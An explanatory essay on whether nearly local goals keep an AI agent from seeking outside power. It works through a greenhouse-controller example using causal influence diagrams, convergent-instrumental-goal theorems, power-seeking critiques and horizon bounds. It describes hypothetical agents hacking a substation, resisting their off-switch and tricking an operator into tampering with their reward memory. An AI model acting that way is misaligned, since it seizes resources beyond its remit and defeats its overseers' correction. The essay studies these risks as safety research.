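# Nearly local goals: how much safety a weak causal link to the outside world provides

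## Local goals, outside variables and the incentive to control them

A local goal is a goal about one bounded part of the world, such as a room, a machine or a single harvest. AI safety researchers are interested in such goals because an agent that cares only about its own part of the world seems to have no reason to interfere with the rest. But almost no part of the world is fully isolated. Power, weather, suppliers and people all affect it from outside, mostly weakly or rarely, so most local goals are only *nearly* local. It is an open question whether near-locality is enough to keep an agent from trying to control the outside world or from resisting correction.

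Suppose a controller runs one greenhouse, and its utility depends only on this season's yield, measured from 0 to 1. The greenhouse is its *domain*, the bounded part of the world whose state fixes the agent's utility. The lamps and heaters run on electricity from the regional grid, which is an *outside variable* because it lies beyond the domain. An outage would chill the crop, so there is an *outside path*, a causal route from an outside variable to domain utility. In any one season, a serious outage has probability 0.002 and would reduce the yield from 0.9 to 0.4. The controller's expected utility is therefore 0.899. Perfect control of the region's grid would raise this to 0.9 by preventing outages, a gain of only 0.002 × 0.5 = 0.001.

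### Why designers want local goals

Local goals are a response to the worry about instrumental convergence, an argument that the AI researcher Steve Omohundro made in 2008. According to this argument, an agent with a goal is likely to pursue power, a position from which arbitrary goals are easier to achieve (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*). A capable system may also have an incentive to resist people who want to change or stop it, because its long-term objective is typically more likely to be achieved if the system keeps pursuing it (Carey, 2024, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*).

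The argument holds only if the outside world can affect the goal. Seizing a power station helps a greenhouse controller only if the power station affects the yield. *A world in which the alignment problem seems lower-stakes* makes the general point that the danger from power-seeking depends on the structure of the agent's environment and is not intrinsic to the alignment problem. Its thought experiment splits the universe into two halves, with no information about utility passing between them until the end of time.

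Cohen and his co-authors tried to design something like that on a small scale. Their theoretical agent, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who types in its observations and rewards. It chooses actions to maximize reward in the current episode only. Opening the door ends the episode, so the agent has already received every reward it was working for before its actions can affect the outside world, and outside power is useless to it. This is very nearly a *closed domain*, one with no outside path the agent can use.

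A greenhouse is not like that, although its goal looks just as local. The essay *Locality of goals* measures locality by how far from the system one has to look to check whether it has achieved its goal. "My sensor reads 23" is about as local as a goal can be, keeping a room at 23 °C is a little less so, and ending cancer deaths worldwide is far less so. A commenter replied that keeping a room warm stops being very local if somebody moves the room across the continent. A goal that can be checked nearby can still be upset from far away. One can check the greenhouse's yield by walking through the door, but events hundreds of kilometres away might ruin it by way of a transmission line.

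Even a perfectly closed domain would also provide only limited safety. Locality removes the controller's incentive to interfere with things that don't affect the greenhouse. But switching the controller off directly affects the yield, wherever the operator is, so locality doesn't remove the incentive to interfere with the off-switch.

### Two tests on a causal diagram

Researchers use *causal influence diagrams* to say exactly when an agent has a reason to control something. These are graphs of a decision problem with three kinds of node. Decision nodes stand for the agent's choices, utility nodes for what it is trying to maximize, and chance nodes for everything else of interest in the environment. Arrows stand for direct causal influence and never form a loop. An arrow into a decision node is called an information link, and it means the agent observes the variable at the arrow's start before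 it chooses. *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, draws decisions as squares, utilities as diamonds and chance nodes with rounded edges. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) also uses this notation to set out its problem.

The greenhouse needs four nodes. The controller's settings for heat, light and water are the decision, the yield is the utility, and the grid and the indoor climate are chance nodes. Arrows run from the settings and the grid to the climate, and from the climate to the yield.

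In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) proved two results that let one identify incentives from such a diagram. One concerns *value of control*. A variable has positive value of control if the agent could achieve higher expected utility by choosing how that variable behaves as well as choosing its own policy. The value is the most domain utility the agent would give up for that power. A diagram allows positive value of control exactly when a directed path leads from the variable to utility after irrelevant information links are removed.

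Everitt, Fox and colleagues illustrate irrelevant links with a Mr Jones, who decides each morning whether to water his lawn. He sees the weather forecast and whether the newspaper has come. In the causal graph, a path runs from the newspaper to his decision and on to the greenness of the grass. But once he has the forecast, the newspaper's arrival gives him no further information about the grass, so the best policy can ignore it. Formally, a link from an observation to a decision is irrelevant if the graph alone shows that the observation is independent of the utility downstream of the decision, given the decision and everything else the agent observes. Removing the newspaper's link leaves it with no path to the grass, but the weather still has one, and Mr Jones would gain from controlling the weather if he could.

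He cannot, which is why value of control overstates what an agent will try to do. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program. It would always be valuable for the program's opponent to resign immediately, even when the program has no way to make that happen. Only control that the agent can exert through its own decision matters for its behaviour.

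An *instrumental control incentive* captures this. Suppose the agent has two copies of its decision, one acting on the world only through the variable in question and the other acting through every other channel. The incentive is present if, under every optimal policy, the choice made with the first copy affects expected utility. A diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable exactly when a directed path runs from the decision, through that variable, to utility.

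Suppose first that the controller can operate only the valves, lamps and heaters. The grid has a path to the yield through the indoor climate, so it passes the test for value of control, and that value is 0.001 by the arithmetic above. But no arrow leads from the settings to the grid, so the controller has no instrumental control incentive on it, just as Mr Jones has none on the weather.

If the controller is given an internet connection, it can write to the electricity company, buy up reserve capacity or break into a substation's software. This adds an arrow from the decision to the grid, which completes a path from decision to grid to climate to yield, so the diagram now allows an instrumental control incentive over the grid. The goal and the link between grid and greenhouse are the same as before, and only the agent's ability to affect the grid has changed. A designer who felt safe in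 the earlier case was therefore relying on the controller's inability to affect the grid, since the goal itself provided no protection. The extra arrow may exist without an internet connection, because the controller's settings already affect the grid if the lamps draw enough current to strain the local line.

The test deliberately leaves out side effects. If the lamps disorient moths outside, and the moths don't affect the yield, there is no instrumental control incentive on the moths, even if every optimal policy disturbs them. Carey's thesis has a separate concept for this, the impact incentive, which applies when the variable and the utility are both downstream of the decision, whether or not a path leads from one to the other.

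Distance in time can limit control incentives just as distance in space can. *MONA* (2025) applies the same path test to a training method that optimizes an agent for its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval of each step. At each step, the agent has a control incentive on the current state and on its rewards for that step, but not on later states, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner also has one on every later state.

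### What a path proves

If the diagram has no path, there is no incentive, whatever numbers are attached to the arrows. If there is a path, the diagram only *admits* the incentive, meaning that the incentive exists for at least one choice of numbers. Carey says that graphical criteria in general can rule out an incentive but not confirm one, and that nobody has yet established how often an incentive is present when the graph permits it.

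The proof that a path is enough for an incentive to be possible implies little about weak paths. Carey's thesis constructs a model in which every variable along the path copies the one before it. Utility then equals the agent's choice, 1 or 0, so everything the agent could gain comes through that path. The greenhouse controller with an internet connection has a path of the same form, worth only 0.001, and the test does not distinguish between the two cases.

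Filling in the real numbers helps less than one might hope, because any difference in expected utility, however small, satisfies the definition. Suppose that securing the grid has a gain (g) of 0.001 in expected yield, but takes up money and attention at a cost (c) of 0.01. The best policy then leaves the grid alone. The incentive is still present, because the imaginary first copy of the decision acts only through the grid and skips the cost, so choosing "secure the grid" with that copy raises expected yield from 0.899 to 0.9. A controller can therefore meet the definition of having an instrumental control incentive on the grid and still be certain never to touch it.

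The absence of a path is a much firmer guarantee, but it applies to the causal diagram, which may differ from the model the agent acts on. Cohen and colleagues raise this problem with their own design, BoMAI. The agent might come to model its reward as the number stored in a certain memory cell instead of the number the operator typed. It could then have a reason to trick the operator into starting some process, after leaving the room, that tampers with the cell. If nobody had ever tampered with the memory, both models would fit all of the agent's experience. They propose penalizing models that need more memory to run during an episode, and their safety proof assumes that models which track the outside world need more. They conclude informally that "nice" properties of a diagram do not guarantee nice behaviour, and *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021),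 a later paper on the same agent, repeats this point.

Everitt and colleagues, who devised the tests, write that their results "will not help with subtler comparisons, such as the relative strength of different incentives". They see this as a tradeoff, since the tests allow firm conclusions without knowing any quantities. (They also concede that the diagrams struggle with causal links that change over time.) Carey's thesis lists the same limitation about strength and says that only detailed knowledge of how strong the causal relationships are could overcome it. This limitation is the central problem for a nearly local goal, because the designer already knows that the path from the grid to the greenhouse exists and needs to know whether a path worth 0.001 is dangerous.

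### Measuring the path and the search

Two quantities make the question precise, one for the path and one for the agent.

The measure for the path uses *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The event "the yield drops to 0.4" has probability 0.002 with the grid as it is and 0 with a grid that never fails. No other event's probability differs by more, so the distance between the two distributions is 0.002. *Path strength*, written δ, is the largest change, measured by this distance, that any setting of an outside variable can make to the distribution of outcomes in the domain.

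"Any setting" includes harmful ones. Forcing an outage would raise the probability of a ruined season from 0.002 to 1, a distance of 0.998. That distance would matter to someone who wanted to threaten the greenhouse, but a controller that maximizes yield has no reason to force an outage. Its incentive depends on δ = 0.002, which counts only improvements.

Since utility runs from 0 to 1, δ is an upper bound on the gain from controlling an outside variable. The gain may be much smaller, because δ also doesn't reflect how much the changed outcomes matter. For example, a variable that could reliably raise the yield from 0.899 to 0.9 would have a δ of 1, because it replaces one certain outcome with another, but controlling it would be worth only 0.001.

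*Optimization power* measures, in bits, how selective a search is. An agent that generates n candidate plans and carries out the best one applies about log₂ n bits. Choosing the best of 8 plans takes 3 bits, and each doubling of the number of plans adds one more. This matters because the controller will choose a plan that works through the grid only if that plan is among the candidates and has a higher yield than the others.

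There are three main views of what a designer should conclude. One is that only a closed domain, with no path to the outside, is safe, because a strong enough optimizer will use anything that raises its utility, even by 0.001 or less. Another is that a weak path gives only a small incentive, so the controller will leave the grid alone as long as interfering with it would lose more than 0.001 of the yield. The third is that safety comes from limiting the search, since a controller that picks from a modest number of ordinary growing plans will seldom come across one that involves the grid, however much that plan would raise its utility.

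## The view that any path at all is too much

An exact maximizer always carries out the plan with the highest expected utility, no matter how small its lead over the next best. If securing the grid had no downside, such a controller would do it for the extra 0.001 of expected yield, or even for an extra billionth. On this view, weakening the path between grid and greenhouse provides no safety. Only a closed domain does, because it alone reduces the gain from every outside plan to exactly zero.

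The argument also covers paths nobody has thought of. The yield depends a little on the water company, the price of fertilizer, the neighbours' pesticides and the council's planning decisions. A maximizer that can influence any of these has a reason to do so whenever doing so brings a net gain.

### Regions, resources and cheap lunches

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) turned this argument into theorems in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They wanted to answer writers who doubted that a powerful AI would trouble people at all, such as the physicist Frank Tipler, who held that resources are so abundant that powerful agents will leave humanity alone.

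Their model universe has a finite number of regions, each in some state. At every time step the agent chooses an action for each region, and the region's next state depends only on that action and its current state. The agent holds a pool of resources, such as energy, materials or technology, which it divides among the regions. The resources allocated to a region determine which actions the agent can take there, and each region returns some resources to the pool after the step. The agent's total utility is the sum of a separate utility for each region's final state, and the agent follows a strategy that maximizes this sum.

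Regions affect each other only through the pool, so every outside path in this model runs through resources. In the greenhouse example, one region is the greenhouse and another is the surrounding district, including the grid. An agent is *indifferent* to a region if it assigns the same utility to every state of that region. An agent with a local goal is indifferent to every region but one.

The theorems concern what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a *cheap lunch*, a plan for one region that may borrow resources but never uses them up, and that eventually yields something extra. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to make and later generate more than that. A *free lunch* is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start.

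**Theorem 1.** Suppose the agent has an optimal strategy, and could add to it a cheap lunch in a region the agent is indifferent to, using only resources that the strategy leaves idle. Then at least one optimal strategy takes resources from that region. The lunch returns everything it borrows, so the rest of the strategy is unchanged, and the agent doesn't mind what state the region ends up in. Total utility therefore stays the same, so the strategy with the lunch is optimal too.

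This makes interference merely permissible. The agent has no reason to take or refuse the lunch, and the model doesn't specify which of several optimal strategies the agent will choose. That is awkward even for a designer who has managed to close the domain. Closure removes every reason to interfere with the grid but gives the agent no reason to leave it alone, so a maximizer might disrupt the grid simply because of how it breaks ties.

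**Theorem 2.** Now suppose the gains from the lunch would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without taking anything from that region. Then *every* optimal strategy takes resources from the region, because taking the lunch beats the best strategy that takes nothing.

The condition is only that the agent does better by some amount, however small, and path strength (δ) doesn't appear in it. Suppose the controller can raise the expected yield by taking reserve capacity from the grid, and doing so uses up nothing the greenhouse needs. Then leaving the grid alone is not an optimal strategy, whether the rise is 0.001 or 0.000001.

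Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that cares somewhat about the region. Suppose the difference between the region's best and worst states is worth at most Δ to the agent. If taking the region's resources adds more than Δ elsewhere, every optimal strategy still takes them, because the gain outweighs even the worst damage. A controller that could lose at most 0.0004 in utility from what happens to the district would still interfere for a gain of 0.001. If it could lose 0.002, the theorem would no longer apply, but the controller might still interfere.

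### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of cells, and each cell holds a 0, a 1 or an X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns the cell into an X and releases one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Its utility is the number of 1s at the end, weighted by region.

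Suppose the greenhouse is the row 0 0 0, with a weight of 1, and the district is the row 1 0 1, with a weight of 0. Using only the greenhouse, the controller can burn one cell to turn another into a 1, which leaves X 1 0 and a utility of 1. Burning the last 0 would release energy but leave no 0 to turn into a 1. If the controller burns all three of the district's cells, it can turn the whole greenhouse into 1s and reach a utility of 3. No other strategy does as well, so the district ends as X X X.

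If the greenhouse starts as 1 1 0, the controller needs only one unit of energy. Every optimal strategy burns at least one of the district's cells, as Theorem 2 requires. Theorem 1 applies to the other two cells, since burning them and leaving them are equally good.

Giving the district some weight changes what the controller does there, but it doesn't make the controller stay out:

| Greenhouse at the start | Weight of each 1 in the district | Best utility without touching the district | Best utility overall | What every optimal strategy does to the district (1 0 1) |
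|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | Burns all three cells |
| 1 1 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | Burns at least one cell |
| 0 0 0 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 3 | Burns all three cells |
| 0 0 0 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 3.2 | Burns the 0 and keeps both 1s |

Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that their agent, whatever its values, leaves no region alone. If it cares little about a region, it burns the region for energy. If it cares a lot, it rearranges the region to suit its own preferences, which are unlikely to match those of the people who live there.

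Their answer to Tipler follows from the same reasoning. Richer resources elsewhere don't protect the nearby ones, because the agent can collect both. A critic has to argue that taking the nearby ones as well would lose the agent more than it gained. Likewise, having better ways to raise the yield, such as adjusting the vents, doesn't make the grid safe from the controller, which can adjust the vents and then turn to the grid.

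### Why a modest goal doesn't help

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a designer can't avoid all this by giving a maximizer a goal it can finish. Suppose an AI has the goal of making a million paperclips, and has made them. If it reasons sensibly, it never gives zero probability to having miscounted or having faulty sensors. Making a few more paperclips or counting again would therefore always raise the probability of success a little, and the AI has no better use for its spare resources.

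Soares illustrates the same point with the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, whose task is to fill a cauldron. Its utility is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. Even with this limited-sounding task, the broom can always use idle resources to become slightly surer that the cauldron is full.

In the greenhouse, a finite goal can even strengthen the incentive to secure the grid. Suppose the designer replaces "maximize the yield" with "reach a yield of at least 0.8", worth 1 for success and 0 for failure. The normal harvest of 0.9 passes, but the harvest of 0.4 after an outage fails, so the risk of an outage reduces expected utility from 1 to 0.998. Securing the grid is now worth 0.002, twice as much as before. A pass mark of 0.3 would remove this incentive, because even a crop damaged by an outage would pass, but the incentive to guard against every other cause of failure, including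 a faulty weighing scale, would remain.

Another early idea for a low-impact AI was to make it care only about its assigned region and that region's boundary. The objection was that such an agent has no reason not to turn the rest of the universe into computing power for optimizing its region. One suggested fix was to forbid the agent from trusting any computation run outside the boundary. That would make outside computers useless to it, but it wouldn't prevent other side effects outside the region. For example, the agent might build self-replicating machines with a safeguard that controls them only inside its region.

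### Three ways to close a domain

*A world in which the alignment problem seems lower-stakes* describes a universe split into two physically separate halves, one with humans and one with the AI. Total utility is the sum of what happens in the two halves. Nothing the AI does affects the human half, so that half adds the same constant to the expected utility of every plan and doesn't change which plan the AI prefers. This holds if the AI uses something like causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes. The essay concedes that under some other theories, the AI might commit itself to making things as bad as possible for humans unless the human half was also arranged entirely to suit the AI. Separation also prevents people from correcting the AI later. A commenter pointed out that they would have to write down its goal once and get it right, because any information coming back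 would give the AI a way to affect them.

Full separation is more than the argument requires, because an incentive to control the outside needs a causal path that leaves the domain and returns to the agent's utility. Cohen and colleagues block only the return. Their agent's work can leave the sealed room, but only after the last reward of the episode, and if someone opens the door early, every remaining step earns a reward of 0. Given their assumption about memory, they prove that a severe enough penalty on models that use more memory can make it as likely as one wants that, from some episode onwards, the agent plans only with models in which outside effects of its current actions can't change its current reward. The theorem doesn't specify when that episode comes, and until then the agent may act on a model with a return path that doesn't exist. The evidence for the assumption is also slight,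 namely that among above-median entries on a public leaderboard for game-playing agents, memory use rose with the size of the environment. A greenhouse controller couldn't easily copy the design, since a growing season lasts months and the grid supplies power throughout, which leaves time for outside effects to reach the controller's utility.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a way to remove a path from the agent's goal while leaving it in the world. The designer chooses a variable that the agent should not use as a means, and training scores each action as if that variable behaved as it would under some default policy. A greenhouse controller trained this way would get no credit for securing the grid, whatever the real effect on the yield, but it could still switch on a backup heater in an outage. In a toy test, an agent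 could walk the long way to an ice cream for a reward of 1, or push a person into a river and take the short way for a reward of 10. The standard agent pushed the person. The agent with the path-specific objective took the long way, though it would take the short way if the person had fallen in for some other reason. The method doesn't prevent side effects. In a simulated recommender system, it slowed the drift in users' preferences but didn't stop it, and preferences drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random. So the method is safe only if the chosen variable is unlikely to be harmed by actions that aren't aimed at it. The designer also has to identify the path in advance, and beyond a single time step the method needs a simulator or further assumptions, because experiments alone can't determine the effect along one path.

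### What the theorems assume

The theorems are valid, so the dispute is about whether their conditions describe real agents. One condition is that the agent maximizes exactly. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that this assumes a more or less omniscient agent, and that their results may reveal little about which strategies a limited algorithm will find. They defend the weaker claim that a powerful approximate maximizer would probably strip the same regions of resources if it could work out how.

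The lunch must also repay what it uses. *New paper*, the announcement of the work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares was executive director, says the resources must be useful enough to outweigh what is lost in extracting them. Securing the grid isn't a cheap lunch if it loses 0.01 and gains 0.001, so Theorem 2 doesn't cover it. Defenders of the strict view can reply that the loss depends on the controller's ability. A controller that would lose 0.01 by lobbying the electricity company might find that a well-written email achieves the same with almost no loss. To rely on this condition, the designer has to show that *every* plan through *every* path loses more than it gains, and missing a single exception defeats the argument. I think this is the best reason to take the strict view seriously, and it doesn't depend on the details of the model.

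The theorems also don't specify how much the agent takes. Interference, as they define it, includes any action that brings in new resources, from seizing a power station to burning a single cell of the district. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect agents to trade and cooperate as long as that gains them more than force would.

### Thorstad's objections and Tarsney's general result

The philosopher David Thorstad's critique of such theorems, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), centers on this question of degree. Thorstad separates three claims: that power would help agents with many different goals, that such agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, even with no risk of being caught. Only the third claim supports fears of catastrophe,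 and Thorstad argues that the theorems don't establish it.

Thorstad finds Theorems 1 and 2 plausible but unsurprising. An agent that cares nothing for people will treat them badly, much as people who care nothing for coffee beans grind them up. The model doesn't explain why designers would give a low weight to the region where people live when they could give it a high one. Thorstad also suggests simple remedies, such as bounding the agent's utility, or multiplying the utility of each act by the estimated probability that humans would judge it not to be catastrophic.

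Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that capable systems may understand morality too well to pursue a badly specified goal by any means. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o answered no and gave moral reasons. This is weak evidence about behaviour, since the model was answering a hypothetical question.

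Several of these objections are no longer convincing when the goal is local. Thorstad asks why anyone would build an agent that is indifferent to the region where people live, but the designer of a local goal has chosen to make the agent indifferent to everything outside the greenhouse. Theorem 2 applies to the controller even though its utility is already bounded between 0 and 1. If a controller spares the grid because it understands that blackouts hurt people, it cares about the outside world, so its safety comes from that concern rather than from the locality of its goal.

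The objection about degree still holds. A controller whose goal is one season without an outage may only need to secure one transmission line for a few months. Theorem 2 implies that the controller will act on the grid in some way, but not that it will try to control the region.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, agrees that the existing theorems rest on narrow assumptions, such as separate regions with fixed rules for producing resources. But Tarsney also proves a more general result that assumes only an agent that maximizes expected utility and a finite tree of choices and chance events. This result is the best reply to the charge that the conclusion depends on an artificial model. Tarsney measures power by the set of *lotteries* (probability distributions over outcomes) the agent can bring about.

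Suppose a stronger position offers every lottery that a weaker one offers, and also lets the agent adjust each of them slightly in any direction. Then any agent that prefers some outcomes to others strictly prefers the stronger position. There, it can take the weaker position's best lottery and move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, which raises expected utility. This argument also applies to a local goal, because it only requires the controller to prefer some yields to others.

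Tarsney acknowledges that real choices nearly always involve tradeoffs, so an agent will rarely face two positions that compare so neatly. For instance, a controller that spends money on the grid has less to spend on heating. Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Some agents find most outcomes nearly ideal and mainly want protection against the few bad ones, while others find most nearly worthless and want to make the few good ones more likely.

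The result is most useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. Tarsney expects such power to tempt most maximizers, unless their prospects without it are already very good or seeking it has serious downsides. The greenhouse controller nearly meets the first exception, since it can already expect 0.899 out of a possible 0.9.

Tarsney shows that an agent will run some risk of a bad outcome to reach a position that is more powerful in this sense, provided the risk is small enough. Suppose that a failed attempt on the grid would lead the operator to switch the controller off, and that the crop would then die, giving a yield of 0. If the attempt fails with probability p, its expected yield is (1 − p) × 0.9, which is more than 0.899 only if p is below about one in 900. An exact maximizer would therefore make the attempt only if the risk of failure were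 below that threshold.

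## The view that a weak path gives only a small incentive

Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved that an exact maximizer will act on the grid for any net gain, but their theorems don't establish how much it would give up to do so. The greenhouse controller would give up at most 0.001 of a season's yield, which is ten kilograms of tomatoes if a perfect season produces ten tonnes. The case for tolerating a weak path is that the controller will leave the grid alone whenever the money, attention or risk involved in interfering with it is worth more to the controller than those ten kilograms.

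### The wizard's fee

Decision analysts have long measured the value of control in this way. In 1990, J. E. Matheson proposed asking how much a decision maker should pay a hypothetical wizard who could control an uncertain variable perfectly. Shachter and Heckerman, in *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, calculate this fee as the decision's value with the wizard's help minus its value without it. The fee is the size of the value of control that the graphical test detects.

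The wizard can make the variable depend on circumstances instead of fixing it at one value. Shachter and Heckerman describe a company that must choose its inventory before it knows the demand. Making the forecast always read "highest demand" would be worthless to the company, because the forecast would no longer carry any information, but making it accurate could be very valuable. Similarly, a grid that failed only on mild afternoons would be as valuable to the greenhouse controller as one that never failed.

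Real interventions are messier than wizardry. In the horror story of the monkey's paw, which Shachter and Heckerman use as a warning, a man wishes for wealth and receives it through the death of his son. The wish changed his wealth, as he intended, but it also changed something he valued more. A controller that breaks into a substation's software might trip the very line it wanted to protect. The wizard's fee is therefore a ceiling on what a sensible agent would give up for real control of a variable. (An attempt might also happen to improve other outside variables, but those have fees of their own.)

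The controller uses an outside path only if the gain g exceeds the cost c, both measured in domain utility.

### How much one change can be worth

It takes only a short calculation to show why path strength (δ) is an upper bound on the gain. Call P the distribution of outcomes in the greenhouse when the controller leaves the grid alone, and Q the distribution when it sets the grid as it likes. If u(x) is the utility of outcome x, the gain is the sum, over all outcomes, of

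u(x) × [Q(x) − P(x)].

Outcomes that control makes less likely add nothing to this sum or reduce it, so leaving them out can only make the total larger. For the outcomes that remain, u(x) is at most 1, so replacing it with 1 can also only make the total larger. The result is the total probability that control adds to the outcomes it makes more likely, which is the total variation distance between P and Q. That distance is at most δ, so

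g ≤ δ.

In the greenhouse, δ is 0.002 and the true gain is 0.001. The bound is twice as large because it allows for an outage that cuts the yield from 1 to 0, while the outage in this example cuts it from 0.9 to 0.4. With the pass-or-fail goal of reaching a yield of 0.8, an outage cuts utility from 1 to 0, so the gain equals the bound.

The controller might also change its behaviour once the grid was secure, for instance by replacing gas heaters with electric ones. The bound still holds if δ is the largest shift in yield under any behaviour the controller might adopt. The new behaviour would then have produced a yield on the ordinary grid within δ of its yield on the secure grid, and the controller's best behaviour on the ordinary grid produces at least as much as the new behaviour would there.

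This derivation doesn't depend on how clever the agent is. A superhuman planner may find a way to secure the grid that loses it less, but a secure grid is still worth at most δ to it. This is consistent with the theorems about exact maximizers, which still take any net gain. The disagreement is then about how much an agent loses by interfering.

### How the bound grows over time

So far, the season has counted as a single step. Over many steps, an agent can benefit repeatedly from the same weak path, and small early changes can affect everything that follows.

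Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced the *simulation lemma* in reinforcement learning in 2002. It limits how wrong an agent's estimate of its future reward can be when its model of the world is slightly wrong. The same mathematics limits how much the agent's future reward can differ between a world in which it controls the outside variable and one in which it doesn't.

Suppose the agent acts for H steps and earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each. Both worlds start in the same state, and at each step the outside variable can shift the probabilities of the next state by at most δ. After one step the two distributions over states differ by at most δ, after two steps by at most 2δ, and after t steps by at most tδ. By the one-step bound, the expected reward after t steps also differs by at most tδ. Adding up the differences from t = 0 to t = H − 1 gives

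total gain ≤ δ × H(H − 1)/2.

The largest possible total reward is H, so as a share of the maximum the gain is at most about δH/2. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give this as the standard bound for a fixed number of steps. (Their formula has a 4 where this one has a 2, because they use a measure of distance that is twice the total variation distance.) They also prove that it is too pessimistic over long horizons. The simple argument adds a further δ at every step, as though the path could go on shifting probability that it has already shifted, and the total eventually exceeds 1. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the two distributions overlap. At least a fraction 1 − δ of the overlap survives each step, which leads to a bound on the total gain of

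H − [1 − (1 − δ)^H]/δ.

For a path strength of one in a million per step, the two bounds compare as follows:

| Horizon (H) | Simple bound, as a share of the maximum | Lobel and Parr's bound, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 0.048 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 10,000,000 | 5 (no limit at all) | 0.90 |

If a step is one minute, a thousand steps last less than 17 hours, and a million last nearly two years. The path is worth almost nothing over a thousand steps, but over a million it could be worth more than a third of all the reward the agent might ever get, which would justify a very large effort to control it. A path's strength therefore means little without a horizon. Using shorter steps doesn't reduce the incentive, because halving the length of a step roughly halves δ but doubles H.

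Lobel and Parr's bound can't be improved, because they construct a case that reaches it. One state gives a reward of 1 at each step and the other gives 0, and in the altered world the good state turns into the bad one with probability δ and never recovers. The danger grows over long horizons because the damage lasts. A greenhouse of old grapevines would be similar if a single frost killed them for good. If the grower could replant after every frost and lose only one step's harvest, the gain would be at most δ per step, which is at most a share δ of the maximum over any horizon.

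Even when damage doesn't last, a long horizon can make an outside plan worthwhile, because the agent may take a loss once and benefit repeatedly. A controller that cares about one season won't give up 0.01 to gain 0.001. If it added up the yields of twenty seasons and could secure the grid permanently by giving up the same 0.01, it would gain 0.02 and go ahead. The designer's decision to count only this season's yield therefore does much to keep the incentive small.

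A yield that the grower weighs only at the end of the season is a milder case than a reward at every step. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves that after H steps the two distributions differ by at most Hδ or 1, whichever is smaller, and that the same bound applies to the difference in the expected value of a final payoff between 0 and 1. If the season is divided into 150 days, each with an outage risk of about 0.0000133, the bound is again 0.002.

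### Worst cases and averages

All these bounds assume that δ is the largest shift from any outside setting the agent could bring about, and they fail if δ is an average.

Suppose the electricity company could choose among a thousand maintenance schedules. The greenhouse does equally well under 999 of them. The last one sends it waste heat from a nearby plant, which gives it an even chance of a perfect yield of 1 instead of 0.9. The average shift in probabilities across schedules is 0.0005, but the worst case is 0.5. An agent that can influence the choice will aim for that one schedule and gain 0.05, a hundred times the 0.0005 that the average would suggest.

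Worst cases are hard to compute, which makes averages tempting. Congeduti, Mey and Oliehoek (2020), in *Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction*, studied agents that plan with a small local model and a learned prediction of how the rest of the world will affect it. In one example, a rover explores a planet while a satellite sometimes sends it a route. The satellite's choices depend on its battery and perhaps on much else, but the rover needs to predict only whether a route will arrive. Congeduti and colleagues proved that the reward lost through poor predictions is at most a constant times the square of the horizon times the *largest* prediction error in any situation. They consider this maximum too conservative in many cases and hope to replace it with an average in later work. In their experiments with the rover, traffic lights and firefighters, lower average errors were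 associated with better performance.

An average may be fine for that purpose, since the satellite follows a fixed policy and nobody is looking for the situation in which the prediction is worst. An agent with an incentive to control the outside world would look for such situations. Past records are also a poor guide to the worst case, because they cover only the settings the grid has been in.

The effects of outside paths also add up. If the controller can influence fifty outside variables, and each can shift the outcome by at most 0.002 whatever the others are doing, then controlling all of them could be worth as much as 0.1. Securing one of them may not be worth the effort, but a general resource such as money or political influence might secure all fifty at once. The relevant δ is therefore the one for everything outside the greenhouse combined. A designer who checks each path separately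 can find each one harmless and still leave the controller with a considerable incentive.

### Making interference more expensive

Designers can also work on the other side of the rule and raise the cost. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose giving an AI the utility function

U = u − μR,

where u rewards the task, R is a penalty for affecting the world, and μ sets the weight of the penalty. They want u to have an upper limit that is fairly easy to approach, so that the AI can't justify a huge impact by a huge success. Since the yield runs from 0 to 1, the greenhouse controller already meets this condition.

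Measuring impact is the hard part. Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world with one in which the AI never switched on, perhaps because a signal failed to get through a noisy wire. One of their proposals is to describe the world by billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. R is then the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of their values. This resembles path strength in the opposite direction, because it measures what the controller does to the outside world rather than what the outside world can do to the greenhouse. Probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so with this version of R the designer has to rely on a large μ. Armstrong and Levinstein also consider penalizing an AI according to how easily someone could later detect that it had ever been running.

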